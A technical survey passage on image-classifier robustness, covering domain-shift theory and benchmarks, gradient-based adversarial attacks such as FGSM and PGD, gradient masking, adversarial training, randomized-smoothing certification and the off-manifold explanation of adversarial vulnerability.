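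Handwritten digits are a good example. Levi and colleagues test their training method on a shift from MNIST to USPS, a set of digits from American mail. One could turn an MNIST 4 into a typical USPS 4 by gradually changing its slant, proportions and stroke width, and it would remain a legible 4 throughout. The shift follows the manifold of handwritten digits, apart from small differences due to scanning and resizing.

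PACS, a common dataset for studying domain shift, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes of object. Levi and colleagues give the set of photo-realistic images as an example of a data manifold. By this standard, a line drawing of a dog is off the manifold because it has no fur texture, shading or background, yet researchers routinely treat going from photographs to sketches as domain shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ask why anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to classify cartoons at all.

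One reply is that the relevant manifold is wider and contains all depictions of objects, in any style, so the displacement between photographs and sketches can lie on it. The general idea of a data manifold allows this, but it makes the claim that domain shift stays on the manifold much harder to test. A blurred photograph of a dog also depicts a dog, and so does a photograph with an imperceptible adversarial perturbation. If the manifold includes everything a person can recognise, all three threats stay on it and it no longer separates them. If it is widened only when a new domain requires it, the claim is true by definition and cannot be tested.

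The claim is testable if the manifold is fixed before anyone looks at the target images. In the flat model, one would estimate $M$ from the source images and then calculate, for each target image $x$, the share of its squared length that lies off the subspace:

$$\frac{\|x-MM^{\top}x\|^2}{\|x\|^2}.$$

A share near zero would support the claim, whereas isotropic noise has a share of about 99%. A test on real images would need a model of the source data that allows for curvature.

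The answer would also depend on the training set. Sketches would probably lie off the manifold for a network trained only on photographs, but not for one trained on web images, which include many drawings. "On-manifold" therefore describes a relation between an image and a particular dataset.

### A bound on the target error

Ben-David and colleagues avoid the question of which manifold to use by comparing the two domains through the classifiers themselves. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of classifiers that training could produce, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ on the source and the target. For two-class problems, they prove that every $h$ in $\mathcal H$ satisfies

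$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le \varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda,$$

where $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the distributions of source and target inputs. The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the quantity that ordinary training tries to reduce. The divergence is

$$d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_S,D_T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\Big|P_{x\sim D_S}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]-P_{x\sim D_T}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\Big|.$$

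Half of the $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence is the largest difference between the two domains in how often a pair of classifiers in $\mathcal H$ disagrees. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T$ that a single classifier in $\mathcal H$ can achieve.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be this best joint classifier. The classifier $h$ can be wrong on the target only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. They can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these together gives the bound.

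In an invented example, $h$ has a source error of 4%. The pair of classifiers whose disagreement rate differs most between the two domains disagrees on 5% of source images and 17% of target images, so half the divergence is 12 points. The best joint classifier has an error of 1% on the source and 2% on the target, so $\lambda$ is 3 points. The target error of $h$ is therefore at most 4 + 12 + 3 = 19%.

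The divergence depends only on where classifiers disagree, so it can be estimated from unlabelled images, which adds a term to the bound for sampling error. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more easily it separates them, the larger the divergence. Estimating $\lambda$, however, requires target labels. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that $\lambda$ is zero if both domains share a labelling rule and $\mathcal H$ contains that rule. But if two hospitals label the same X-rays differently, $\lambda$ may be large. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that reducing the divergence may not be enough when no classifier does well on both domains.

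The bound contains no perturbation size because it doesn't match source images with target images. Its divergence term depends on how often images from each domain fall in regions where classifiers in $\mathcal H$ disagree. Two photographs from the same domain can differ in almost every pixel, yet the divergence between a domain and itself is zero. A scanner that adds a faint mark to every image barely changes the images, but the divergence can be large if some classifiers in $\mathcal H$ respond to the mark.

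For deep networks, the bound is more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee. These networks are so flexible that two of them may agree on nearly all source images and disagree on nearly all target images. Half the divergence is then close to 100%, so the bound puts no useful limit on the target error, which has to be measured instead.

### Accuracy on an unseen domain and on the worst group

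The simplest way to measure robustness to domain shift is to train on several domains and test on another. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz standardised this procedure in DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets, each with several domains. Each domain is held out in turn, and the score is the average accuracy on the held-out domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training on all the available domains with eight methods designed or adapted for unseen domains.

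Ordinary training averaged 67.0%, and the best of the other methods averaged 67.2%. On PACS, ordinary training reached 97.8% when photographs were the unseen domain, but 79.1% for sketches and 78.0% for cartoons. The high figure for photographs is partly an artefact of pretraining the networks on ImageNet's photographs.

These comparisons depend heavily on how researchers choose settings such as the learning rate. In a version of MNIST with coloured digits, the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. A method called invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% on this dataset when researchers chose its settings using held-out images from the training domains, and 70.2% when they used labelled images from the test domain, which would not be available in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

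An average can also hide a failure on a small group. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) assembled ten datasets with realistic shifts and treated each as a mixture of domains. In some, the test domains are entirely new. In others, the test domains also occur in training but in different proportions, and the score is usually the accuracy on the worst domain. One network that classified land use in satellite photographs was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. If nine in ten test images came from the Americas and the rest from Africa, its average accuracy would still be 53%.

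The table gives the results of ordinary training on five of the datasets, in per cent.

| Dataset and task | Shift | Score | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tumours in tissue images | new hospital | average accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| iWildCam, animal species | new cameras | F1, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| GlobalWheat, wheat heads in fields | new countries | average accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
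| FMoW, land use from satellites | later years | worst region's accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| CivilComments, toxic online comments | different group proportions | worst group's accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |

The drop from the "without shift" figures may not be due to domain shift alone. Wheat heads are harder to detect where the plants grow densely, so a network tested in a new country may do worse because the task is harder there. Koh and colleagues controlled for this in the wheat and satellite datasets by also training networks on a mixture that included target images and testing them on the target. They did not do so for the Camelyon17 figures, so some of the 23-point gap may reflect harder images at the new hospital. Results on the new hospital's images also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

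WILDS shows that realistic shifts can seriously reduce performance, but not how often they do, because Koh and colleagues deliberately selected datasets with large drops. They also list datasets in which the shift caused no appreciable drop, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different places.

### ImageNetV2 and effective robustness

Even a small shift can reduce accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the process used to create the original. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most of the networks they tested. AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best network from 82.9% to 72.2%.

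The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new accuracies well:

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{original accuracy}-20.2\%.$$

Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate photographs, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. If the drop had instead come from overfitting, after years of tuning networks against the original test set, newer networks would have lost more accuracy than older ones. The slope above 1 means that they tended to lose less.

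As with corruption error, a good score under shift may only reflect general accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced *effective robustness* to separate the two. If a network $f$ has accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_1$ on the original test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ on the shifted one, its effective robustness is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

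where $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary network with the same original accuracy. They estimated $\beta$ from 78 networks trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method. To do this, they converted each accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fitted a straight line to the converted values. Recht and colleagues' line would give a perfect classifier only 90.8% on the new test, while a rising line in logits takes 100% to 100%.

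Suppose a network scores 80% on the original test and 73% on the shifted one, where the baseline predicts 68%. Its effective robustness is 5 points. But a training method can produce positive effective robustness and still lower accuracy under shift. Suppose a method lowers another network's original accuracy to 70%, for which the baseline predicts 57% under shift, and the network gets 60%. Its effective robustness is 3 points, even if it scored 68% under shift without the method. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy that a method produces, which is −8 points here.

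They evaluated 204 networks. On ImageNetV2 and three other test sets of unmodified images, few networks with high original accuracy rose clearly above the baseline, and most of those had learned from far more data than ImageNet. Their gains were small. For example, a network trained on 11,000 classes gained 2.1 points. More data did not always help, since one network trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points below the baseline. Training on only part of ImageNet lowered accuracy on both the original test and ImageNetV2 but left effective robustness unchanged.

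Effective robustness is harder to interpret for vision-language models such as CLIP. The baseline describes networks trained on ImageNet, for which the original test set resembles the training data and the other is shifted. A model trained on captioned web images has not learned specifically from the source of either test set, so both may be shifted for it, or neither. As with ImageNet-C, a high score may come from training data that happened to resemble the shifted test set. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline may depend on more than accuracy on the original test set.

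### Shifts that occur together

Most of these measurements treat each shift as a single change, but a model moved to a new hospital may face new equipment and different patients at once. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) varied several image attributes separately and together. They evaluated 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of source and target datasets, with over 100,000 models in all.

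In one of their datasets, the task is to name simple shapes. In a *spurious correlation*, nearly all training squares might be red and nearly all hearts blue, while at test time each shape is equally likely to be any colour. In *low data drift*, some colours are rare in training but as common as the others at test time. In *unseen data shift*, a colour appears only at test time.

Combining shifts usually lowered accuracy further, except when one of them was spurious correlation. Spurious correlation alone lowered accuracy more than the other two shifts did together, and adding either of them to it made almost no difference. A network that has learned to use colour instead of shape may already misclassify most of the images that another shift would affect. Methods that helped against one shift generally helped against the others too. Simple data augmentation, such as random changes to the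 colour and geometry of training images, worked better overall than most of the specialised methods. Pretraining on ImageNet raised the average accuracy of a small network, ResNet-18, from 62.4% to 81.5% on the controlled datasets and from 53.9% to 61.6% on three real-world ones.

Jeon and colleagues also tested seven vision-language models without training them on the tasks. Their accuracy averaged 82.3% on the controlled datasets but only 32.2% on the real-world ones, which covered animal species, satellite images and tumours. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The results also don't measure a loss caused by shift, because these models had no source domain in the experiment. A model may have scored low on tissue images simply because it had learned little about tumours. A poorly worded question could also lower accuracy by up to 37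 points.

The length of a displacement along the manifold does not capture spurious correlation, the most damaging shift in Jeon and colleagues' study. Their training data included 1% counterexamples, such as a few blue squares, so the test images did not have to lie far from all the training data. The shift mainly changed how often familiar attributes occurred together. The divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound can reflect this change, because a classifier that uses colour and one that uses shape disagree far more often on the target than on the source.

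## Adversarial perturbation: definition, geometry and measurement

Corruption robustness is an average over many changes, but an attacker looks for the worst change to each image, which calls for a maximum instead. For a network $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, an image $x$ and its correct label $y$, an adversarial perturbation is a solution of

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big),$$

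where $L$ is the loss and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. The parameters and the label stay fixed. Nothing in the formula checks that $y$ is still the right label for $x+\delta$, so researchers choose $\varepsilon$ small enough that a person would give the same answer as before.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) gives a second definition of an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The length of that change is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. Levi and colleagues similarly describe an attack as a search for the shortest path to the boundary. The maximisation, by contrast, usually uses the whole allowance, even if a tenth of it would have caused the error.

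### Size limits and the threat model

Most research measures the size of a perturbation $\delta$ by its $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ norm. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary length, $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, $\max_i|\delta_i|$. For CIFAR-10, with colour values from 0 to 1, the usual limits are 0.5 in $L_2$ and 8/255, or about 0.031, in $L_\infty$.

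The $L_\infty$ limit allows the attacker to change all 3,072 values by 0.031 at once, which gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of 1.74. The attacker reaches the $L_2$ limit by changing a single value by half its range, or every value by about 2.3/255. Perturbations within either limit are much shorter than the ordinary sensor noise in the earlier example, which had a standard deviation of 0.1 and a length of 5.5.

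A size limit is one part of a *threat model*, which states what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows every parameter and can compute gradients. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker must either submit images and observe the outputs, or compute the change on another network and hope that it also fools the target. The attacker may want one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. A robustness figure means little without its threat model, since a network that withstands changes of 8/255 may fail at 16/255 or under a slight rotation. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues list other ways to measure the size of a change, including how visible it is and how far it moves the image along the data manifold.

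### Attacks that follow the gradient

For a small change, the loss rises by roughly $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the input gradient. Under an $L_2$ limit, the best choice is a step of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction of $g$. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, the attacker can set each colour value independently, so the best choice moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

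$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g).$$

This is the *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM, which Ian Goodfellow and two co-authors introduced in 2014. It needs only one gradient computation.

In the flat model, such a step changes the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights look like draws from a normal distribution, a step of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image about 1.4 units towards the decision boundary. Changing every colour value by 8/255 with randomly chosen signs moves the image just as far from the original in both norms, but typically only 0.03 units towards the boundary or away from it.

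A real network's gradient changes as the image moves, so one big step can go astray. *Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1}=\operatorname{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping operation keeps each colour value within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Attackers often run the procedure several times, each from a different random point within this limit. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) mostly uses a step size of $0.15\,\varepsilon$, with 20 steps for white-box attacks. Over 20 such steps, a colour value can move a total distance of up to $3\,\varepsilon$, changing direction along the way, and still end within the limit.

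### The square root of the dimension

In the flat model, a change aimed at the boundary was about 55 times (the square root of the dimension) as effective as sensor noise of the same length. Along a random line through the image, the median distance to the boundary is about 82 times the shortest distance, because many lines run almost parallel to the boundary.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend this result to networks with curved boundaries. They also consider an attacker who can aim, but only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. If $d$ is the ambient dimension and $r^*$ is the smallest change that succeeds without this restriction, the smallest change that succeeds within the subspace has a length of about

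$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\|_2.$$

With $m=d$ this is the ordinary attack, and with $m=1$ it is a random line, for which the exact factor varies a lot between lines. Because the factor grows only as a square root, an attacker who controls just 1% of the dimensions, chosen at random, needs a change only ten times longer than the minimum, which may still be too faint to see.

The proof assumes that the boundary between any two nearby classes is smooth and almost flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. A flat boundary has room for balls of any size, but a sharp bend has room only for small ones. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, the ball at the most sharply bent point must have a radius at least 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. The condition is far stricter for a single random line. Corners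 where three classes meet do not violate the condition, because it applies to two classes at a time.

Fawzi and colleagues could not check this assumption directly because curvature is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so they tested the prediction on four networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In subspaces from a quarter to a hundredth of the ambient dimension, the measured length averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length. This close agreement covers only convolutional networks from 2016 or earlier and does not extend to single random lines. They also altered a picture using only faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The network labelled the altered picture a pineapple, although it looked the same as the original.

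The theorem relates two distances. It explains why a network can withstand noise and still be easy to attack, but not why its decision boundary is so close to ordinary images.

### Robust accuracy and hidden gradients

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. There are too many possible changes to test them all. Even if each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image could only go up or down by exactly 8/255, there would be $2^{3072}$ combinations, a number with 925 digits. Researchers therefore run strong attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, this gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because an untried attack might succeed. In an example from the documentation of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, one network's accuracy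 on 50 images is 58% under a simple PGD attack and 54% under a stronger attack.

The error can be much larger if a defence spoils the gradient that the attack relies on, a problem known as *gradient masking*. Suppose a two-class network gives an image a score of 3 and the true label is $+1$. The logistic loss then changes at a rate of about 0.05 per unit of score, which is large enough for FGSM to use. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 reduces the rate to about $e^{-300}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient and its sign are then zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged. The decision boundary has not moved, but the attack now fails, and a careless evaluator would report that the network is robust. An attacker can restore the gradient by dividing the scores by 100.

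Other defences mask gradients in less obvious ways. If a network first rounds colour values to a few levels, a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded values the same, so the gradient is again zero. Attackers get around this by replacing the rounding with a smooth function when they compute the gradient. If an attack that uses no gradients works better than one that does, the defence may be masking gradients.

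In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released *AutoAttack*, a fixed set of four attacks intended to make such mistakes harder. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the usual loss, and the other pushes towards particular wrong classes using a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

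RobustBench tests every network with AutoAttack and also records the lowest robust accuracy demonstrated for it. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 score between 0 and 1.35% on its CIFAR-10 list. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. One defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the gradient jump erratically. It scored 18.50% under AutoAttack, but many more restarts of Square Attack, together with one gradient attack, reduced that to 7.40%. Another defence added a block based on a differential equation to a network with a robust accuracy of 66.56%, which seemed to raise the figure to 71.28%. Perturbations computed on the original network and applied to the modified one reduced it to 64.20%, below the original figure.

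Something similar happened to MeanSparse, a 2024 method that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. Under AutoAttack, it appeared to add between 1 and 2 percentage points to the robust accuracy of two leading CIFAR-10 networks, and 2 points to that of a CIFAR-100 network. But according to the scores on RobustBench, all three modified networks were slightly less robust than the originals under attacks that replaced the suppression step with a smooth approximation. The best of them fell from 75.28% to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's 73.71%. So when two networks differ by a point or two under AutoAttack and one contains an unusual component, their ranking is not very reliable.

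### Adversarial training

The most successful defence has been to train on attacked images. *Adversarial training* places the attacker's maximisation inside the usual minimisation of the loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

For each batch of training images, adversarial training holds the network's parameters fixed and runs a few PGD steps to find changes to the images that raise the loss. It then takes an ordinary training step, adjusting the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images with their original labels. For the next batch, it runs PGD again on the updated network.

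In the flat model, the inner maximum has an exact solution. Under an $L_2$ limit, the worst change lowers the score for the correct class by $\varepsilon\|w\|$, so the worst-case logistic loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-y f(x)+\varepsilon\|w\|}\big).$$

An image with a score of 3 and the label $+1$ has an ordinary loss of 0.05. If $\varepsilon\|w\|$ is 2, its worst-case loss is 0.31. Training can lower the worst-case loss by raising the score or by shrinking the weights, including off-manifold weights that don't affect the score of an unaltered image. For a deep network, PGD only approximates the maximum loss, so adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, and measuring the finished network's robustness still requires attacking it.

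Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. It reduces the computation by training first on small images with one-step attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. For a medium-sized transformer, shrinking the images in the first phase cut computation by about 75% and lowered accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack by only 2 points. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) applies the same min-max objective to CLIP and to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images.

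### The best scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table shows how robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 has risen for perturbations of up to 8/255 in $L_\infty$. All rows except the last come from RobustBench. WideResNets are a family of convolutional networks, and the two numbers in each network's name give its depth and width.

| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | – | 94.78 | 0.0 |
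| WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training with PGD | 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| WideResNet-28-10, with extra unlabelled images | 2019 | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| Modified WideResNet-70-16, with 50 million synthetic images | 2023 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| WideResNet-94-16, with 300 million synthetic images | 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Large vision transformer, with synthetic images | 2025 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

The clean accuracies of the first network and the 2023 network differ by only 1.5 points, but their accuracies under attack differ much more. Under attack, the 2023 network scores 71.07%. Out of 100 test images, it classifies about 71 correctly even when attacked, another 22 correctly only when not attacked, and the other 7 incorrectly either way.

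The transformer in the last row comes from Wu, Song and colleagues' *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. It does not appear on RobustBench, but it has the highest score that no later attack has reduced. Training on synthetic images made a large difference. A smaller transformer that Wu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10's own images had a clean accuracy of 77.2% and withstood a 40-step PGD attack on 56.9% of images. With nine synthetic images for every real one, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%.

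On ImageNet, the usual $L_\infty$ limit is 4/255. The leaderboard's best entry has a robust accuracy of 62.12%, but it uses MeanSparse, so a better attack may well lower that figure. With their training schedule, which needs less compute, Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% under AutoAttack on RobustBench's 5,000 images. Their network has about a billion parameters and was trained on over a billion captioned web images. Although they trained it only against $L_\infty$ changes, it beat earlier networks trained the same way by about 14 points under $L_2$ attacks and 13 points under $L_1$ attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes.

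RobustBench is somewhat out of date, since its newest networks are from 2024 (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). Researchers still rely on it. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) evaluates 17 ImageNet classifiers from the leaderboard.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training. Bunzel looked up that figure for 184 of the 186 networks on RobustBench. With the $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks was on average 7.6 points lower than that of their ordinarily trained counterparts. On ImageNet it was 8.5 points lower. The average gap was 3.5 points for CIFAR-10 with the $L_2$ limit of 0.5, and 17.5 points for CIFAR-100.

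These averages are rough. For about half the networks, Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related architecture. The ImageNet comparisons all use the same architecture, but the ordinary and robust versions often followed different training recipes. The difference in accuracy ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) compares ordinary and adversarial training more directly, using three sizes of one transformer trained both ways on ImageNet. Ordinary training gave clean accuracies of 80.4 to 82.7%, and adversarial training lowered them by about 10 points.

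Robustness now reduces clean accuracy less than it used to. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust networks rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, though better architectures account for some of the improvement. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, adding synthetic images raised clean and robust accuracy together. This shows that the two are not strictly opposed and suggests that at least part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from having too few training images. However, Bunzel cites a theoretical result in which the trade-off is inherent, and all the leading robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary ones.

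### Certification by randomized smoothing

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, while *certification* gives a lower bound by proving that no allowed change to a given image can alter its predicted class. The most widely applicable method is *randomized smoothing*, which builds a new classifier from an existing network. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common prediction.

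Take the two-class case, and let $p$ be the probability that the network gives the winning class on a noisy copy. The smoothed classifier's answer then cannot change within an $L_2$ distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

To see why, suppose an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$. The whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and some may land where the network gives the other answer. For a given $p$, the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics identifies the arrangement that is worst for the defender: the network gives the winning class everywhere on one side of a hyperplane at right angles to $\delta$, and the other class beyond it. In that case, the winning class's probability drops to

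$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $R$. Any other arrangement leaves the winning class with at least this probability.

A linear classifier has this worst-case arrangement, so the formula gives the true distance to the boundary for the flat model. In the earlier example, sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 pushed an image 0.1 from the boundary across it about 16% of the time. So $p$ is about 0.84, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1, and the radius is 0.1.

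In practice, $p$ has to be estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence. If the network gives the same answer on all of 1,000 noisy copies, $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With $\sigma=0.5$, this certifies a radius of 1.23. Getting the same answer on all of 100,000 copies raises the radius only to 1.91. More noise would allow a larger radius, but it also obscures more of the image. At $\sigma=0.5$, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image already has a length of about 28, and the underlying network usually needs training on noisy images to classify them well.

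The share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$ is a lower bound on its robust accuracy for $L_2$ changes of up to $\varepsilon$. The bound applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. It also gives only a weak guarantee against $L_\infty$ changes. Changing all 3,072 colour values by the same amount produces an $L_2$ change about 55 times that amount, so a radius of 1.16 covers $L_\infty$ changes only up to about 5/255. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, the same radius covers less than 1/255.

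Other certification methods work with $L_\infty$ limits directly, by bounding the network's outputs over all allowed changes. RobustBench includes a five-layer network for which such a calculation proves a robust accuracy of at least 32.24% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 32.64%, so the true value is known to within 0.4 percentage points, but the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

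## Why training leaves a network sensitive to off-manifold directions

An ordinarily trained network can tell photographs of cats from photographs of trucks almost perfectly, yet its decision boundary passes within an imperceptible distance of nearly every one of them. Levi and colleagues attribute this to off-manifold directions, in which the training data constrain the network least. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

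1. Real images lie on or near a set of low dimension.
2. Training constrains the network's output only on that set and close to it.
3. The output stays sensitive to changes in the directions that training leaves unconstrained.
4. An attack takes the shortest route to an error.

If all four premises hold, attacks should mostly move inputs off the manifold. There is fairly good evidence that image data is low-dimensional, although estimates of its dimension differ. Attacks that search for the smallest change take the shortest route by definition, and attacks that climb the gradient do so approximately. Most of the dispute is about how training affects a network's behaviour off the manifold.

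### How far training constrains the output

The training loss depends only on the network's output at the training images. Because the output is continuous, fixing it at one image also restricts it nearby, but the loss does not determine how far this restriction extends.

Adversarial training adds off-manifold images to the training set. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) explains why this takes so much data. The attacker can start from any point on the manifold and move a distance of up to $\varepsilon$, so a robust classifier has to be correct throughout a tube of radius $\varepsilon$ around the manifold. The tube has as many dimensions as the ambient space, even if the manifold has few. The paper proves that in some simple settings, a method that guarantees correct answers only within $\varepsilon$ of each training image needs far more images to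 be correct throughout the tube than nearest-neighbour classification, which gives every input the label of the closest training image.

In the flat model, images lie on a 30-dimensional subspace of a 3,072-dimensional space. A point at height $h$ off the subspace, directly above a spot a distance $r$ from the nearest training image, is within $\varepsilon$ of that image only if $r\le\sqrt{\varepsilon^2-h^2}$. Volume in the other 3,042 dimensions concentrates near the edge, so about 95% of the tube lies at heights above $0.999\,\varepsilon$, where $r$ can be at most $0.045\,\varepsilon$. Covering 30 dimensions at that spacing takes about $10^{40}$ times as many images as covering them at a spacing of $\varepsilon$. Adversarially trained networks nonetheless withstand attacks on many test images, so they must generalise well beyond the neighbourhoods of their training images.

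### Unconstrained directions need not be sensitive

A network isn't necessarily sensitive to directions that training leaves unconstrained. In the flat model, the off-manifold weights $w_{\text{off}}$ don't affect the score of an unaltered image, so neither the training loss nor the clean accuracy depends on them. But they do affect the image's distance from the decision boundary. The table is for an image with a score of 1 and on-manifold weights of length 1.

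| Length of $w_{\text{off}}$ | Distance to the boundary | Off-manifold share of the shortest path's squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 99% |

Each image on the manifold gets the same score from all four classifiers. Off-manifold changes don't affect the score of the classifier with no off-manifold weights, so the shortest attack on it stays on the manifold. The argument therefore needs another reason to expect large off-manifold weights, and researchers have proposed several.

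### Weights that keep their random starting values

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, trace the sensitivity to the random numbers with which training begins. They study the network

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x),$$

where the sign of $N(x)$ gives the class. Each of the $m$ hidden neurons has a weight vector $w_i$, which it multiplies with the input, and an output weight $u_i$. A neuron is active when $w_i\cdot x$ is positive; otherwise it contributes nothing.

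For a training image $x$ with label $y$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weight vector of each active neuron by

$$-\eta\,L'\big(yN(x)\big)\,y\,u_i\;x,$$

where $L'$ is the derivative of the logistic loss. Everything in front of $x$ is a single number, so the update is a multiple of the training image. If all the training images lie in a subspace, all the updates do too, and so does their sum. The part of $w_i$ at right angles to the subspace therefore never changes.

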